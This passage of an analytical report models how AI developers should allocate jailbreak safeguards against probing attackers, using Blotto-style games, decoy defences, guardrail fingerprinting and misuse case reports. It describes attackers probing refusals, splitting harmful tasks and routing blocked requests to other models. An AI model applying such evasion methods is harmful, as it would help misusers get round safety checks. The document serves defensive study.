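If A/D is below u, the attacker has too little effort to match everything he sees, and the developer should spend exactly D every time. If the developer varied its effort, he could win more often by concentrating on the times when it was low. Suppose he has half the developer's effort and always sees what he faces, while the developer still draws evenly from 0 to 2D. He could match any effort up to 0.5D, and match a larger effort x with probability 0.5D/x. He would never spend more than 0.5D on average and would win about 60% of the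 time. If the developer always spends D, he can match it only half the time, so he wins 50%.

If A/D is between u and 1, the developer should keep drawing its effort uniformly at random from 0 to 2D, as it would without scouts. The attacker can match everything his scouts see and still have effort left over. If the developer always spent D, the attacker would know how much to spend even when his scouts saw nothing. With A/D at 0.5 and u at 0.25, the attacker's chance of success would rise from 37.5% to 50%.

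If the attacker has more effort than the developer, the developer should take bigger risks. Against an attacker with twice its effort and no scouts, the developer should put no effort into a given category half the time and otherwise draw the amount uniformly from 0 to 4D. If the attacker's scouts succeed half the time, it should put in no effort two-thirds of the time and otherwise draw from 0 to 6D. This might suit a general who expects to lose most battles, but a company could hardly defend leaving a serious harm category unprotected in two releases out of three.

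The advice to a strong defender is consistent with a result for a related game without scouts. *Strategically revealing intentions in General Lotto games* (2021) studies a game in which one side can publicly commit some of its resources before the contest. If both sides value the battlefields alike, committing this way sometimes helps the stronger side but never the weaker one.

### Why the on-or-off game gives different advice

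In the testing game with equally harmful categories, the developer should choose at random which ones to guard and keep the choice secret. In the graded game, effort can be divided, so a developer facing a weak attacker who scouts well should keep its effort steady and need not hide it.

With two indivisible safeguards and five harm categories, the developer must leave three categories unprotected and can only hide which ones. If it could divide the safeguards, it could give every category two-fifths of one, and scouts would find no category less protected than the others.

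Whether this is an improvement depends on how strong each attempt is. If every attempt can defeat 0.3 of a lock, the even division stops them all, while two whole locks leave three boxes open. If every attempt can defeat half a lock, the even division stops nothing, and two whole locks still protect two boxes. Developers therefore have to know whether a partly built safeguard stops anybody. The graded game is a better model for a cheap classifier that stops casual misuse, but a classifier that is useless until it has been trained on thousands of examples behaves more like a lock.

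### How much an attacker should spend on scouting

Brethouwer and colleagues also let the attacker divide one budget between scouting and strength. Suppose the developer spends D, the attacker has 0.75D, and perfect scouting takes 0.5D, with partial scouting taking proportionally less. If the attacker puts everything into strength, he wins 37.5% of the time. If he spends 0.25D on scouting, u rises to 0.5, the remaining 0.5D is just enough to match everything he sees, and he wins 50% of the time.

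When perfect scouting takes less than D in resources, the attacker should invest in both scouting and strength, keeping u equal to A/D. When it takes more, an attacker with few resources should invest only in strength. Test questions to a language model usually take far less effort than a serious attempt, so the first case is probably the relevant one. Even a weak attacker should then probe, but only until he finds as many openings as he can use. Treating the effort per unit of scouting as fixed is a simplification, as Brethouwer and colleagues acknowledge, because the last details about an opponent usually take more effort to learn than the first.

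### Seeing only a refusal

Somebody who probes a model sees only an answer or a refusal, not how many hours of work went into a safeguard. *The Value of Compromising Strategic Intent in General Lotto Games* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2024) studies a signal closer to this, which reveals only whether the opponent's effort is above a fixed threshold. In a probe, the threshold would correspond to how demanding the test question is.

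In the paper's numerical example, the side with the signal has a budget of 10 against 7, and a threshold of 13 raises its chance of winning from 65% to 73%. For an attacker with half the developer's effort, the paper's formulas give a best threshold of D, which raises the attacker's chance from 25% to 33%. A perfect view would raise it to 50%, so the yes-or-no signal provides a third of the possible gain. A threshold of 2D or more does not help the attacker, and neither does one close to zero. Similarly, an attacker learns nothing from a test question that every safeguard blocks or that none blocks.

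Díaz-García and colleagues require the attacker to keep to his average effort after each signal, so he can't save effort when he sees a strong defence and use it when he sees a weak one. Brethouwer and colleagues considered this rule but rejected it because they wanted to study where the attacker uses his effort best. For an attacker with half the developer's effort and a perfect view, both rules give 50%. For one with equal effort, the stricter rule gives 75% instead of 100%, because the developer can alternate between using no effort and using 2D. The table above therefore overstates the danger from strong attackers who can't move effort from one occasion to another.

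### Dividing effort among several categories

With several battlefields, Brethouwer and colleagues give each its own value and its own u. Both sides first divide their total effort among the battlefields, then play the game with scouts on each. D and A now stand for these totals.

When A is less than D, the developer can cap the attacker's expected gain by putting twice as much effort per unit of harm into categories where u is above A/D as into those where u is below it. An extra unit of the attacker's effort gains him twice as much where he can see what he is facing, so doubling the developer's effort there makes the attacker's last unit equally productive in every category.

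Suppose there are three equally harmful categories and the attacker has half as much total effort as the developer. His scouts succeed 80% of the time in the first category and 20% of the time in the other two. The rule gives half of the developer's effort to the first category and a quarter to each of the others, which limits the attacker's expected harm to 40% of the total possible. Dividing the effort equally would limit it to 45%.

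In this example the ceiling equals the value of the game. Brethouwer and colleagues also derived a lower limit, and the two limits coincide only for some combinations of u and A/D. If both sides have equal effort and the scouts always succeed, the attacker's share could be anywhere between 75% and 100%. The rule guarantees the developer that the attacker's share won't exceed the ceiling, but it may not be the developer's best plan.

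The share doubles suddenly when u crosses A/D, and no developer can measure either number precisely. But a small error near this threshold weakens the guarantee only slightly, because when u is exactly A/D, any amount between the single and the double share gives the same guarantee.

### Attackers who can strike only one category

The standard Lotto game lets an attacker spread tiny amounts of effort over every category. *Beyond Arbitrary Allocations* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) restricts him to one target of his choice at a time, which would fit a criminal group with only enough people for one serious project. The model does not include scouting.

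The example has three targets worth one-half, one-third and one-sixth of the total value. The table shows the share of that value the attacker can expect to take.

| Attacker's effort | Any number of targets | One target only | Developer's best known split in the one-target game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1D | 5% | 4% to 5% | 50%, 33%, 17% |
| 0.5D | 25% | About 20% | 61%, 39%, 0% |
| D | 50% | 30% | 80%, 20%, 0% |
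| 2D | 75% | 37.5% | 100%, 0%, 0% |

Against a weak attacker, the restriction changes little, and the developer still divides its effort in proportion to harm. Against stronger attackers, the developer should abandon the least harmful category first, then the middle one. The weakest attacker chooses the least valuable target 55% of the time, much as the attacker in the on-or-off game favours the least harmful category. In numerical tests where the attacker could strike two of the three targets, the results fell between those for one target and those for all three.

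The standard game thus overstates the damage that a strong but narrowly focused attacker can do, and it spreads the developer's effort too widely against him. Scouting could change these splits, because an attacker who saw that the third category had no protection could take it with almost no effort. But he would gain only a sixth of the total, which may be less than he could expect elsewhere.

### When one breach is enough

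These results all concern the total loss across categories. A developer that fears one catastrophe may care more about whether any attack gets through. For that aim, Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn start from a known formula. With n categories and no scouts, let α = nA/D. The developer's chance of stopping every attack is 1 − α/2 if α is at most 1, and 1/(2α) if it is larger.

With five categories and an attacker who has half the developer's total effort, α is 2.5 and the chance of at least one breach is 80%. In the summed game, the same attacker expects to do 25% of the possible harm. With 16 categories, the chance of a breach rises to 94%, while the expected harm in the summed game stays at 25%. An attacker who needs only one success can put all their effort into one category chosen at random, while the developer has to protect every category.

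The developer's best plan also changes to raising and lowering its effort in all categories together, because a strong safeguard in one category is wasted while another is weak. This is similar to the even protection that works against a weak attacker with good scouts, although the total effort still varies at random.

*Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (Afiouni, Černý and colleagues, 2026) compares the two aims in a different model. Only the defender divides effort among the targets, and it must choose one fixed division. Both sides then play a separate small game at each target, where they can randomise. The paper's worst-case measure is the lowest expected payoff at any target, which isn't the same as the chance that no target falls.

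If payoffs change smoothly with effort, this game always has an equilibrium under the worst-case measure, so the defender loses nothing if the attacker sees its division before choosing his tactics. When payoffs are added together, an equilibrium may not exist, and the defender can do worse if the attacker sees its division first. An equilibrium does exist for added payoffs if they rise in direct proportion to effort. Afiouni and colleagues left random divisions to later work, so their result doesn't establish that a fixed division is better than a random one. If both sides divide effort and neither may randomise the division, an equilibrium can fail to exist under either measure.

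### Does a jailbreaker match or withdraw?

The rule that an attacker either matches the developer's effort exactly or spends nothing follows from three assumptions, none of which fits a jailbreaker well: the attacker sees the developer's exact effort, the larger effort always wins, and the attacker decides how much to spend before starting.

A probe tells the attacker only roughly how strong a safeguard is. Success also depends partly on luck, since an attack that fails on the first try may work on the tenth. The attacker usually sees each result at once, so he can start with an hour's work and continue only if the model's answers look promising. He therefore has no reason to work out the matching amount in advance. The rule is more realistic about withdrawing, because an attacker with limited time does have to decide when to give up on a category.

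Luck also affects the developer's plan. Paarporn and Marden's survey of Blotto games covers alternative rules under which more effort makes winning more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the attacker's chance of success is the attacker's effort divided by the total effort of both sides. An attacker with half the developer's effort then wins a third of the time if both sides keep their effort constant. If the developer instead alternated between no effort and double effort, an attacker with constant effort would win every time in the first case and 20% of the time in the second, or 60% on average. The developer should therefore use the same effort every time, whether or not the attacker has scouts. Scouts are then worthless because they can only report what the attacker already knows.

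Keeping effort on a category steady is therefore good advice under this rule, and also under the original rule if the attacker is weak and scouts well. The estimate that scouting can double an attacker's chance of success is much less reliable, because it depends on the assumption that the larger effort always wins.

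## Making probes less informative, dearer or riskier

In both the testing game and the game with scouts, the quality of the attacker's reconnaissance is fixed before play begins. In practice, a language model's developer can partly control it by deciding what a refusal looks like, how many questions one account may ask, and what to publish about its safeguards. Changing any of these takes effort that could go into guarding another category, so the developer needs to know how much damage it would prevent by making probes less useful to the attacker.

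### Worse probes or another safeguard

Sonin's solution for two categories and one safeguard gives a first answer. The table assumes that probes are equally accurate for protected and unprotected categories (a = b), that the lesser category has a harm value of 1, and that the attacker makes one attempt, which always succeeds against an unprotected category.

| Accuracy of probes | Damage if the harms are equal | Damage if one is twice as grave | Damage if one is ten times as grave |
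|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

Making probes less informative helps most when the harms are similar in gravity. If one harm is ten times as grave as the other, the developer guards it at least 91% of the time anyway, so the attacker has little need to probe. In the middle case, reducing probe accuracy from 100% to 80% prevents almost no harm, and most of the benefit comes once accuracy falls below 70%.

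With only two categories, a second safeguard would protect everything, so the comparison with adding a safeguard uses the larger example again. It has five equally harmful categories, two safeguards, and attempts that succeed half the time in unprotected categories.

| Attempts | Two safeguards, 80% accurate probes | Two safeguards, useless probes | Three safeguards, 80% accurate probes |
|---|---|---|---|
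| 1 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 2.25 | 1.66 |

If the attacker has one attempt, reducing the accuracy of probes from 80% to about 67% prevents as much damage as adding a third safeguard. If the attacker has three attempts, accuracy would have to fall below 60% to match the third safeguard. With ten attempts, the attacker can try every category, so even making probes useless would leave far more damage than adding a third safeguard would.

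### Refusals that look alike

The simplest way to make a probe less informative is to word every refusal the same way, whether it comes from the model's ordinary training or from a separate classifier. An attacker may then mistake an ordinary refusal for a strong safeguard, which lowers the specificity b. In the five-category example with one attempt, lowering b from 80% to 50% reduces expected damage from 0.44 to 0.40. Lowering the sensitivity a by the same amount would reduce expected damage to 0.36, because this attacker loses more from missing a safeguard than from a false alarm.

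Attackers can sometimes identify a safeguard even when every refusal is worded identically. In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the guardrail, or safety filter, an AI service was using by observing only whether it answered or refused. They tested services built on two language models, with either no guardrail or one of ten, and looked for four open-source guardrails among them. When the guardrail checked users' requests, they identified all four without error.

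They identified which guardrail product was in use but not which categories it guards well, so the result does not give a value for a or b. But anybody who knows which open-source guardrail a service uses can download a copy and test every category privately, at no risk. Their identification method requires a copy of the guardrail, so proprietary classifiers like Anthropic's are harder to identify. Still, *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) reports that outsiders can approximate a hidden guardrail's decisions by querying the service repeatedly.

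Uninformative refusals also leave honest users unsure what to do next. A chemist who can't tell why the model refused doesn't know whether to rephrase the question, complain or apply for vetted access. But visible safeguards have to block more harmless requests to stay robust, so hiding a safeguard could spare some honest users a refusal while making the remaining refusals harder to contest.

### Decoy answers

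A decoy makes a failed attack look like a success, so an attacker that is fooled stops trying. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, argue that automated attackers use each plain refusal to improve their next try. Their system, ProAct, acts only after the model has refused a request. It writes an answer that looks harmful but contains nothing useful, and a separate evaluator checks whether the answer is convincing. If it isn't, ProAct rewrites it until it passes or the tries run out.

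Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct on six models with four automated attacks and four sets of harmful requests. Averaged over the attacks and request sets, decoys lowered the attack success rate by between 11 and 61 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-5-mini, which was already the hardest to attack on average, had the smallest fall. In the best single case, the rate fell from 94% to zero.

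Decoys were less reliable against an attack that develops over a conversation. On one set of requests, they reduced the attack's success rate against Llama-3-8B only from 79% to 69%. They worked better alongside a filter on the model's output. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the attack succeeded 8% to 26% of the time with the filter alone, and 0% to 2% of the time with decoys added.

These experiments measured how often attacks succeed, which is closest to p in the testing game. Decoys should also lower a, since a protected category that gives convincing false answers looks unprotected. Isaac Sonin listed two similar ideas, "fake locks" and locks that only distort the test results, as possible extensions of his game, but he did not solve either.

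A developer can use too many decoys. If every probe in every category appears to succeed, a is 0, b is 1, and the attacker learns nothing. But suppose probes of protected categories return decoys 90% of the time, while probes of unprotected categories return real answers 80% of the time and refusals 20% of the time. Then a + b is 0.9, and an attacker who knows about the decoys should prefer the categories that refuse him.

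It is unclear how well ProAct would work against people. GPT-4.1-mini ran the attacks and the supporting agents, so the decoys probably had to fool the same model that wrote them. An expert might recognize them at once, and an attacker who expects decoys will check his results.

*Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) tested informed attackers in a related setting, using AI agents that search code for security flaws. Its defence, RedHerring, plants false flaws in the code. The researchers warned one agent, based on the model Qwen3.8-Flash, that the code might contain decoys. It still confirmed 37.2% fewer real flaws than an equally warned agent working on code without decoys, and devoted about 30% of its generated text to the decoys. Even in code without decoys, the warning made the agent find fewer real flaws.

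Checking took effort, so the decoys still hindered attackers who knew about them. If the same is true of jailbreaks, decoys should work best where a false answer takes a long time to detect. A false laboratory procedure could waste weeks, whereas a false hacking program fails as soon as somebody runs it. *HoneyTrap* (2026) describes a defence designed to waste attackers' time with long, vague answers that keep them believing they have almost succeeded.

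Decoys can mislead people whose harmless requests the model refuses. Refusals are often mistaken, which weakens Zhao and colleagues' claim that ProAct leaves the model's usefulness unaffected because it acts only on refusals. With decoys, the biologists whose harmless requests Fable 5's classifiers diverted to a weaker model would have received convincing false science instead. Decoys are therefore a poor match for any classifier with a wide safety margin, and classifiers for the gravest harm categories tend to have the widest margins.

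### Random refusals, bans and identity checks

A developer could also make probes less reliable by adding randomness to the model's behaviour. Some existing defences slightly alter a user's input before the model reads it, but they are meant to break attacks, not confuse probes. Confusing probes would take a lot of randomness. Reducing a single probe's accuracy from 80% to 60% would mean reversing a third of the results. In unprotected categories, honest users would lose a third of the answers they now get. In protected categories, the model would have to answer a third of the requests it now refuses, which is acceptable only if those answers are decoys.

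The attacker can also repeat his probes. If errors are independent and he takes the majority result, 17 probes per category, each 60% accurate, bring him back to 80% accuracy. Noise alone therefore gives little protection, but it increases the number of probes he needs for five categories from 5 to 85, and 85 suspicious questions are easier to notice than 5.

Suppose each probe has a 5% chance of getting the account banned, an illustrative rate. An attacker who makes 85 probes then loses about four accounts. He keeps everything he has learned, so losing an account matters only if it is hard to get another. Without identity checks, bans mostly inconvenience careless attackers, because a new email address takes only a minute to set up. A verified passport or a company registration is much harder to replace.

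Bans and identity checks don't change a or b, but they can reduce the number of attempts, m. In the five-category example, limiting an attacker to one attempt instead of three cuts expected damage from 1.22 to 0.44. Against three attempts, neither making probes useless nor adding a third safeguard would reduce damage as much. In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier (2005) similarly argues that when terrorists have very many valuable targets to choose from, hardening them one by one becomes futile, and raising the cost of mounting any attack may work better.

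Identity checks reduce honest users' privacy, and people without the right documents lose access. Checks can also benefit honest users. For example, Anthropic gives vetted organisations the Mythos models with looser safeguards.

### Spotting a prober across conversations

A developer has to recognise a prober before banning him. One mild question about toxins looks like homework, and a filter that judges each conversation separately can't connect it to the same person's questions about break-ins and forged invoices. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) makes this argument about attackers who split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces, and concludes that detection has to look across a user's separate conversations. *TwinGate* (2026) adds that filters without memory also flag too much complex but legitimate work. Its own detector, which links related requests,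 outperformed earlier detectors, both those with memory and those without.

These systems look for the pieces of one harmful task. A prober who asks one borderline question in each of several unrelated categories leaves a different pattern, so a detector that catches attackers who split up a task may not catch this prober. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that the good results come from monitors that can see the history of requests whose answers the attacker combines, and that an attacker can hide this history by using several unconnected accounts.

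Because probers are rare, even a good detector would mostly flag honest people. Suppose one user in 10,000 is probing, and the detector catches 90% of probers while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. For every 10,000 users, it flags about one prober and ten honest users, who might include journalists, safety researchers and worried parents. Banning all of them would be hard to defend. A developer could respond more mildly, such as by limiting further questions or arranging a human review, but detection would still require storing and comparing private conversations.

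### When every look costs something

Bans and monitoring penalise probing, and researchers on security games have studied how such penalties change the best defence. *Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (An, Kempe and colleagues, 2012) drops the usual assumption that an attacker knows how likely each target is to be guarded. Instead, the attacker watches the guards a few times before striking, and the defender randomly draws a new placement each time. In the basic version, the attacker starts out believing that all placements are equally likely and revises this belief after each observation.

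After only a few observations, the attacker still partly assumes that all targets are equally well guarded, so he favors the most valuable one. A defender who knows this can guard that target more often than it should against an attacker who knew how often each target was guarded.

Better information can even hurt the attacker. In one example, a defender has one guard for two targets worth 1 and 0.99. After one observation, the attacker strikes whichever target he saw unguarded, so the defender has to guard both about equally, and the expected loss is 0.497. After two observations, the attacker has often seen each target guarded once, and then strikes the slightly more valuable one. The defender can therefore guard that target about 61% of the time, which reduces the expected loss to 0.469.

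This trick requires the defender to guess how many times the attacker has looked. An and colleagues tested wrong guesses in 100 randomly generated games with payoffs between −100 and 100. When the attacker made five observations, a defender who planned for four lost an average of 4.7 points compared with the best plan, one who planned for six lost 1.9, and one who assumed the attacker knew the odds exactly lost 35.9.

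A year later, An, Brown and colleagues, in *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution*, put a price λ on each observation and let the attacker decide after each one whether to look again. Later observations change his beliefs less and less, but the price stays the same, so at some point he stops looking and strikes. Let M be the largest difference, over all targets, between his payoff from a successful attack and from a failed one, and let N be the number of possible placements. If he starts with no preference among placements, he strikes at once when the number of observations exceeds

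M/λ − N − 1.

With M = 10 and N = 5, the attacker makes at most 45 observations at a price of 0.2, and at most 20 at a price of 0.4.

In tests with five targets of decreasing value, the defender guarded the most valuable target much more often when looking had a price of 0.6 than when the attacker already knew how likely each target was to be guarded. As the price fell, the difference shrank, because the attacker looked more often and his beliefs came closer to the truth.

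For an AI developer, these results suggest that safeguards should shift toward the gravest categories as probing gets more expensive. In Sonin's game, by contrast, useless probes are a reason to spread protection more evenly. The results differ because Sonin's attacker knows the odds of each placement before probing and will exploit any category the defender neglects, while An and colleagues' attacker starts with a naive belief, which the defender can exploit. When An and colleagues gave the attacker a more realistic initial belief, based on the standard solution of the game, the defender gained less. People who have read Anthropic's policies are unlikely to start by thinking that fraud and biological weapons are equally well guarded. An and colleagues' attacker also sees a new random draw of the defenses with each observation, whereas a released model's safeguards stay the same, so a few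 probes reveal more.

Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, doubt that special plans for poorly informed attackers are worth the effort. They prove that when one side's gain is the other's loss, a defender who always plans for an attacker that knows how likely each target is to be guarded loses little by doing so, once the attacker has made a reasonable number of observations. The maximum loss is roughly proportional to one over the square root of that number, so quadrupling the observations roughly halves it. The bound is weaker when each guard can cover many targets.

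An and colleagues found much larger gains because their random games were not zero-sum. Blum and colleagues confirm that their own result fails in such games, giving an example where the gap is close to one half, on a scale from −1 to 1, even after many observations. A developer that cares only about the harm attackers want to do can plan for well-informed attackers and ignore how much they probe, but one that also fears a shutdown like the suspension of Fable 5 can't rely on the theorem.

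### Publishing which categories are guarded

System cards and policies like Anthropic's name the best-guarded categories, which works against efforts to spoil probes. In the five-category example with one attempt, an attacker who gets this information without probing does damage of 0.50, compared with 0.30 if he knows only the odds.

Bier gives a familiar case for secrecy. Airlines don't announce which flights carry air marshals, because there are too few marshals for every flight and a marshal can't be split between flights. An announcement would send attackers to the unprotected flights. The same reasoning applies to classifiers if, like locks, they give no protection when only partly built.

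Publication has practical advantages that the games leave out. If a company neglects fraud, the people most likely to object are victims, regulators and independent researchers, but they can only do so if they know about the choice. If it is kept secret, attackers may find out first, because they have a reason to probe.

Bier also makes a theoretical case for publication. In her model, the defender can divide its spending as finely as it likes, and the first dollar spent on a target does the most good. The attacker sees the defences and strikes one target, but the defender doesn't know exactly what he wants. A defender that announces its spending can choose the same division it would have chosen in secret, so it does at least as well, and it may do better by steering the attacker toward a less damaging target. If attacking has a cost, a visible defence may also persuade him to give up.

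Bier's argument depends on protection that comes in degrees. With locks, the developer chooses an allocation at random and wants to hide the result, but Bier's defender does best with a fixed division, so there is no random choice to hide. Bier accepts that secrecy may be better when defences are indivisible, or when attackers don't know which targets are valuable and could learn this from what the defender protects.

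A defender can reveal part of what it knows in many ways, without disclosing everything or staying silent. Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Information Disclosure as a Means to Security*, show that a defender gains nothing from revealing information in a zero-sum game, since the attacker can ignore it. But in other games, a defender who knows something the attacker doesn't can gain a lot by revealing some of it.

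Their example is a ranger protecting two rhinos from a poacher. Each day, both rhinos graze in the lowlands or both in the hills, in separate pastures. The ranger knows which area they are in and can guard one of their two pastures. The poacher gains 2 by killing a rhino, loses 1 if caught and loses 0.5 if he finds an empty pasture. If the rhinos are in the lowlands 51% of the time, the poacher can expect to gain slightly more than he loses by going there. The ranger, who loses 10 for each rhino killed, then expects to lose about 2.5 a day.

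Now suppose the ranger announces "lowlands" on 2% of all days, always truthfully, and otherwise says nothing. On the silent days, the rhinos are then equally likely to be in either place, so the poacher can't expect to gain from going out. If he stays at home on those days, he hunts only on the days with an announcement, and the ranger's expected loss falls to about 0.1.

This works because wasted trips hurt the poacher without benefiting the ranger, and because he can check over time that she keeps to her announced policy. A developer may be in a similar position if it knows better than attackers how little its model can help with some kinds of harm. Telling them so might deter people who would need weeks of work for an attempt, but only if they believe the developer.

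A defender can also lie about its defences. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010), in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, found cases where a defender with private information does better by hiding or misrepresenting its defences, even when telling the truth costs less. For example, it can make a weakly defended target look strong. But in the version where the attacker learns the true defences a period later, the deception can't last more than one period. Similarly, anyone who probes a released model can uncover a false claim about its safeguards, and such a claim would also mislead the public.

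The dispute is easier to settle for the most harmful categories than for the rest. In the earlier example with two safeguards and harm values of 100, 4, 3, 2 and 1, suppose a developer always guards the first category and places its second safeguard at random. Announcing the first choice doesn't help attackers, since any attacker would already assume it. If the developer also announces where the second safeguard is, the expected damage rises from 1.85 to at least 3.

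A developer could therefore name the categories it will always guard and keep secret how it divides the remaining effort. Regulators or auditors could see the full division in confidence, which would partly answer the objection about accountability. The division would stay secret only as long as probing stayed difficult.

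## Do attackers go where protection is weakest?

In the testing game, an attacker who finds one category guarded moves on to another, and he ranks the categories by harm the same way the developer does. If either assumption is wrong, the developer's best plan may change. If all attackers were like the fraudster who has no use for biological weapons, they would not move to another category when theirs was guarded, and the developer could simply protect the categories where attackers would otherwise do the most total damage.

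### Three kinds of attacker

Attackers differ in what they do after a failed probe. A fixed-aim attacker wants help with only one kind of harm. He may reword the request, split it into harmless-looking pieces, try another model or do the work without AI. If all of these take too much effort, he gives up. He doesn't try another category, because success there is worth nothing to him.

An opportunist will take any harmful output he can use, so he moves to whichever category looks poorly protected. He most resembles the attacker in the testing game, but he may rank the categories by profit instead of harm.

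A demonstrator wants to show that the model can be broken, perhaps to gain a reputation. If any jailbreak would prove his point, he also looks for the weakest category. But if breaking a strong safeguard earns more credit, a failed probe may make him more determined, and extra protection may attract him. He may do little direct harm and still cause the developer a large loss. Amazon's researchers had no criminal purpose, but their report led to Fable 5's suspension.

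Whether an attacker counts as an opportunist also depends on how the developer defines its categories. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One ran a shop for stolen payment-card records. Another claimed that two companies he had extorted had also paid him rewards for reporting security flaws. These criminals are opportunists if a developer treats card fraud and extortion as separate categories, but they have a fixed aim if it puts both under "cybercrime".

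### After a refusal, most keep their aim

Anthropic's report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas from fraud to weapons. In several of these operations, Claude refused a request and the attacker tried to get the same help in another way. Claude refused nine of an Iranian malware developer's ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less reliably when he divided the work into small tasks and spread them over later sessions. OpenAI saw similar behaviour from a Russian-speaking criminal. ChatGPT refused his direct requests for malicious programs, so he mostly asked for pieces of code that he could use to build them.

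Other attackers switched models. A researcher outside the US spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments that would adapt highly dangerous bird flu viruses to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this work on its stronger models, so all of it took place on two weaker ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and planning. It doesn't claim that the researcher intended harm. The case shows that a safeguard can be useful even when people get round it, if the alternative they turn to is less capable.

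The clearest case of switching between companies also comes from biology. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform's developer had built a fallback to a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. He then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models and included a test that failed if any forbidden request reached Claude.

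Some attackers can continue without the model that refused them. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on clearly the same campaign. The user's other reports mentioned Chinese models running on local computers, but OpenAI did not establish which tools had replaced ChatGPT in this case.

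Attackers sometimes use several models because each does a different task well, so using several doesn't by itself show that safeguards caused a switch. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that one Russian group used ChatGPT to write prompts, apparently for another company's video model. A network of fake dating apps described in Anthropic's report used Claude for conversation and other models for images and short replies.

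An AI laboratory that wanted to copy Claude's reasoning probed first and attacked later, much as in the testing game. It sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the reasoning, and most failed. It then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked. However, the laboratory had a single purpose, so the "boxes" it tested were techniques, not harm categories.

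None of these attackers is known to have switched to a different kind of harm because of a refusal. They looked for weaker protection by trying other wordings, models and companies. This suggests applying the testing game differently, with each box representing one company's protection against one kind of harm. A developer that guards biology well may then lead attackers to try biology on a competitor's model rather than fraud on its own. Its safeguard prevents only the harm its model would have added beyond what the best alternative allows, which may be large for the strongest model and close to zero for an ordinary one.

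### What the companies can't see

These reports can't show how common each kind of attacker is, because they cover only people whom a company detected, and Anthropic describes its cases as notable and novel rather than typical. They probably leave out people who gave up after one refusal, and they miss those who succeeded without attracting attention. An opportunist who failed to get harmful help with biology and returned with a new account to commit fraud would look like an ordinary fraudster.

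Companies also can't see what attackers do after they leave. Anthropic learned so much about the biology platform's fallback partly because the platform's developer had used Claude to write much of the code. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned to use a previously unknown flaw to get round two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. Google concluded with high confidence from the style of the code that an AI model had helped, but did not believe the model was its own Gemini. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. The published cases may therefore include too few of the attackers who switch most easily.

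A larger sample helps only if it records whether attackers switch categories. Anthropic has also published an analysis with 13,873 observations of malicious activity, sorted by hacking technique. It can show which techniques the detected attackers used, but not whether someone who was refused help with hacking then asked about poisons. To measure that, a company could compare accounts that were refused with similar accounts that got an answer, and count how often the next harmful request fell in another category. This comparison would still miss anyone who opened a new account between requests.

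### Metal detectors and hijackings

Terrorism researchers have better data on substitution. William Landes found in a 1978 study that there were far fewer hijackings in the three years after American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. But a count of hijackings can't show whether terrorists switched to other kinds of attack.

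In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Enders and Sandler analyzed all the main types of international terrorist attack together, using quarterly data from 1968 to 1988. They predicted the number of attacks of each type from the earlier numbers of every type, then tested whether the numbers shifted when governments introduced a new policy. They report that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats but increased assassinations, kidnappings and other hostage-taking. According to the University of Alabama's account, Enders found that other complex attacks, such as kidnappings, replaced hijackings one for one.

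Enders and Sandler also found that some types of attack are complements, meaning they tend to rise or fall together. A policy against one type can therefore also reduce another. In the testing game, by contrast, protecting one target can only make the others more attractive.

A 2006 review by Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley combined results from several analyses. According to CrimeSolutions, a US government site that summarises research on crime, the review found that tighter airport security was followed by about 6.8 more non-hijacking attacks per unit of time, a statistically significant increase. The effect on hijackings and other attacks together was not significant. Other attacks may have fully replaced the hijackings, or the data may have been too noisy to reveal a real change in the total.

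The number of attacks also doesn't measure the damage. According to the US science agency NSF, Sandler concluded that when terrorists switched from attacking buildings to attacking people, there may have been fewer incidents but the human toll was greater. A developer that counted only blocked requests could likewise misjudge the harm.

The evidence has serious limits. In its summary of the review, Public Safety Canada notes an almost complete absence of high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures. Governments did not install metal detectors at random, and other things that affected terrorism changed during the same years. The results also concern groups that could use different attacks for the same purpose. Hijacking and kidnapping, for example, both provide hostages to bargain with. The closest parallel in AI is an attacker who switches models after a refusal, not one who switches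 to a different kind of harm.

### When the defender doesn't know what attackers want

In Bier's model, the defender doesn't know the attacker's aims, but the attacker can see the defences, so protecting one target makes an attack on the others more likely. Her main result is that the defender can sometimes do best by leaving a target undefended. The defender may even refuse a free improvement to one target, because leaving that target weak draws attackers away from others where they would do more damage.

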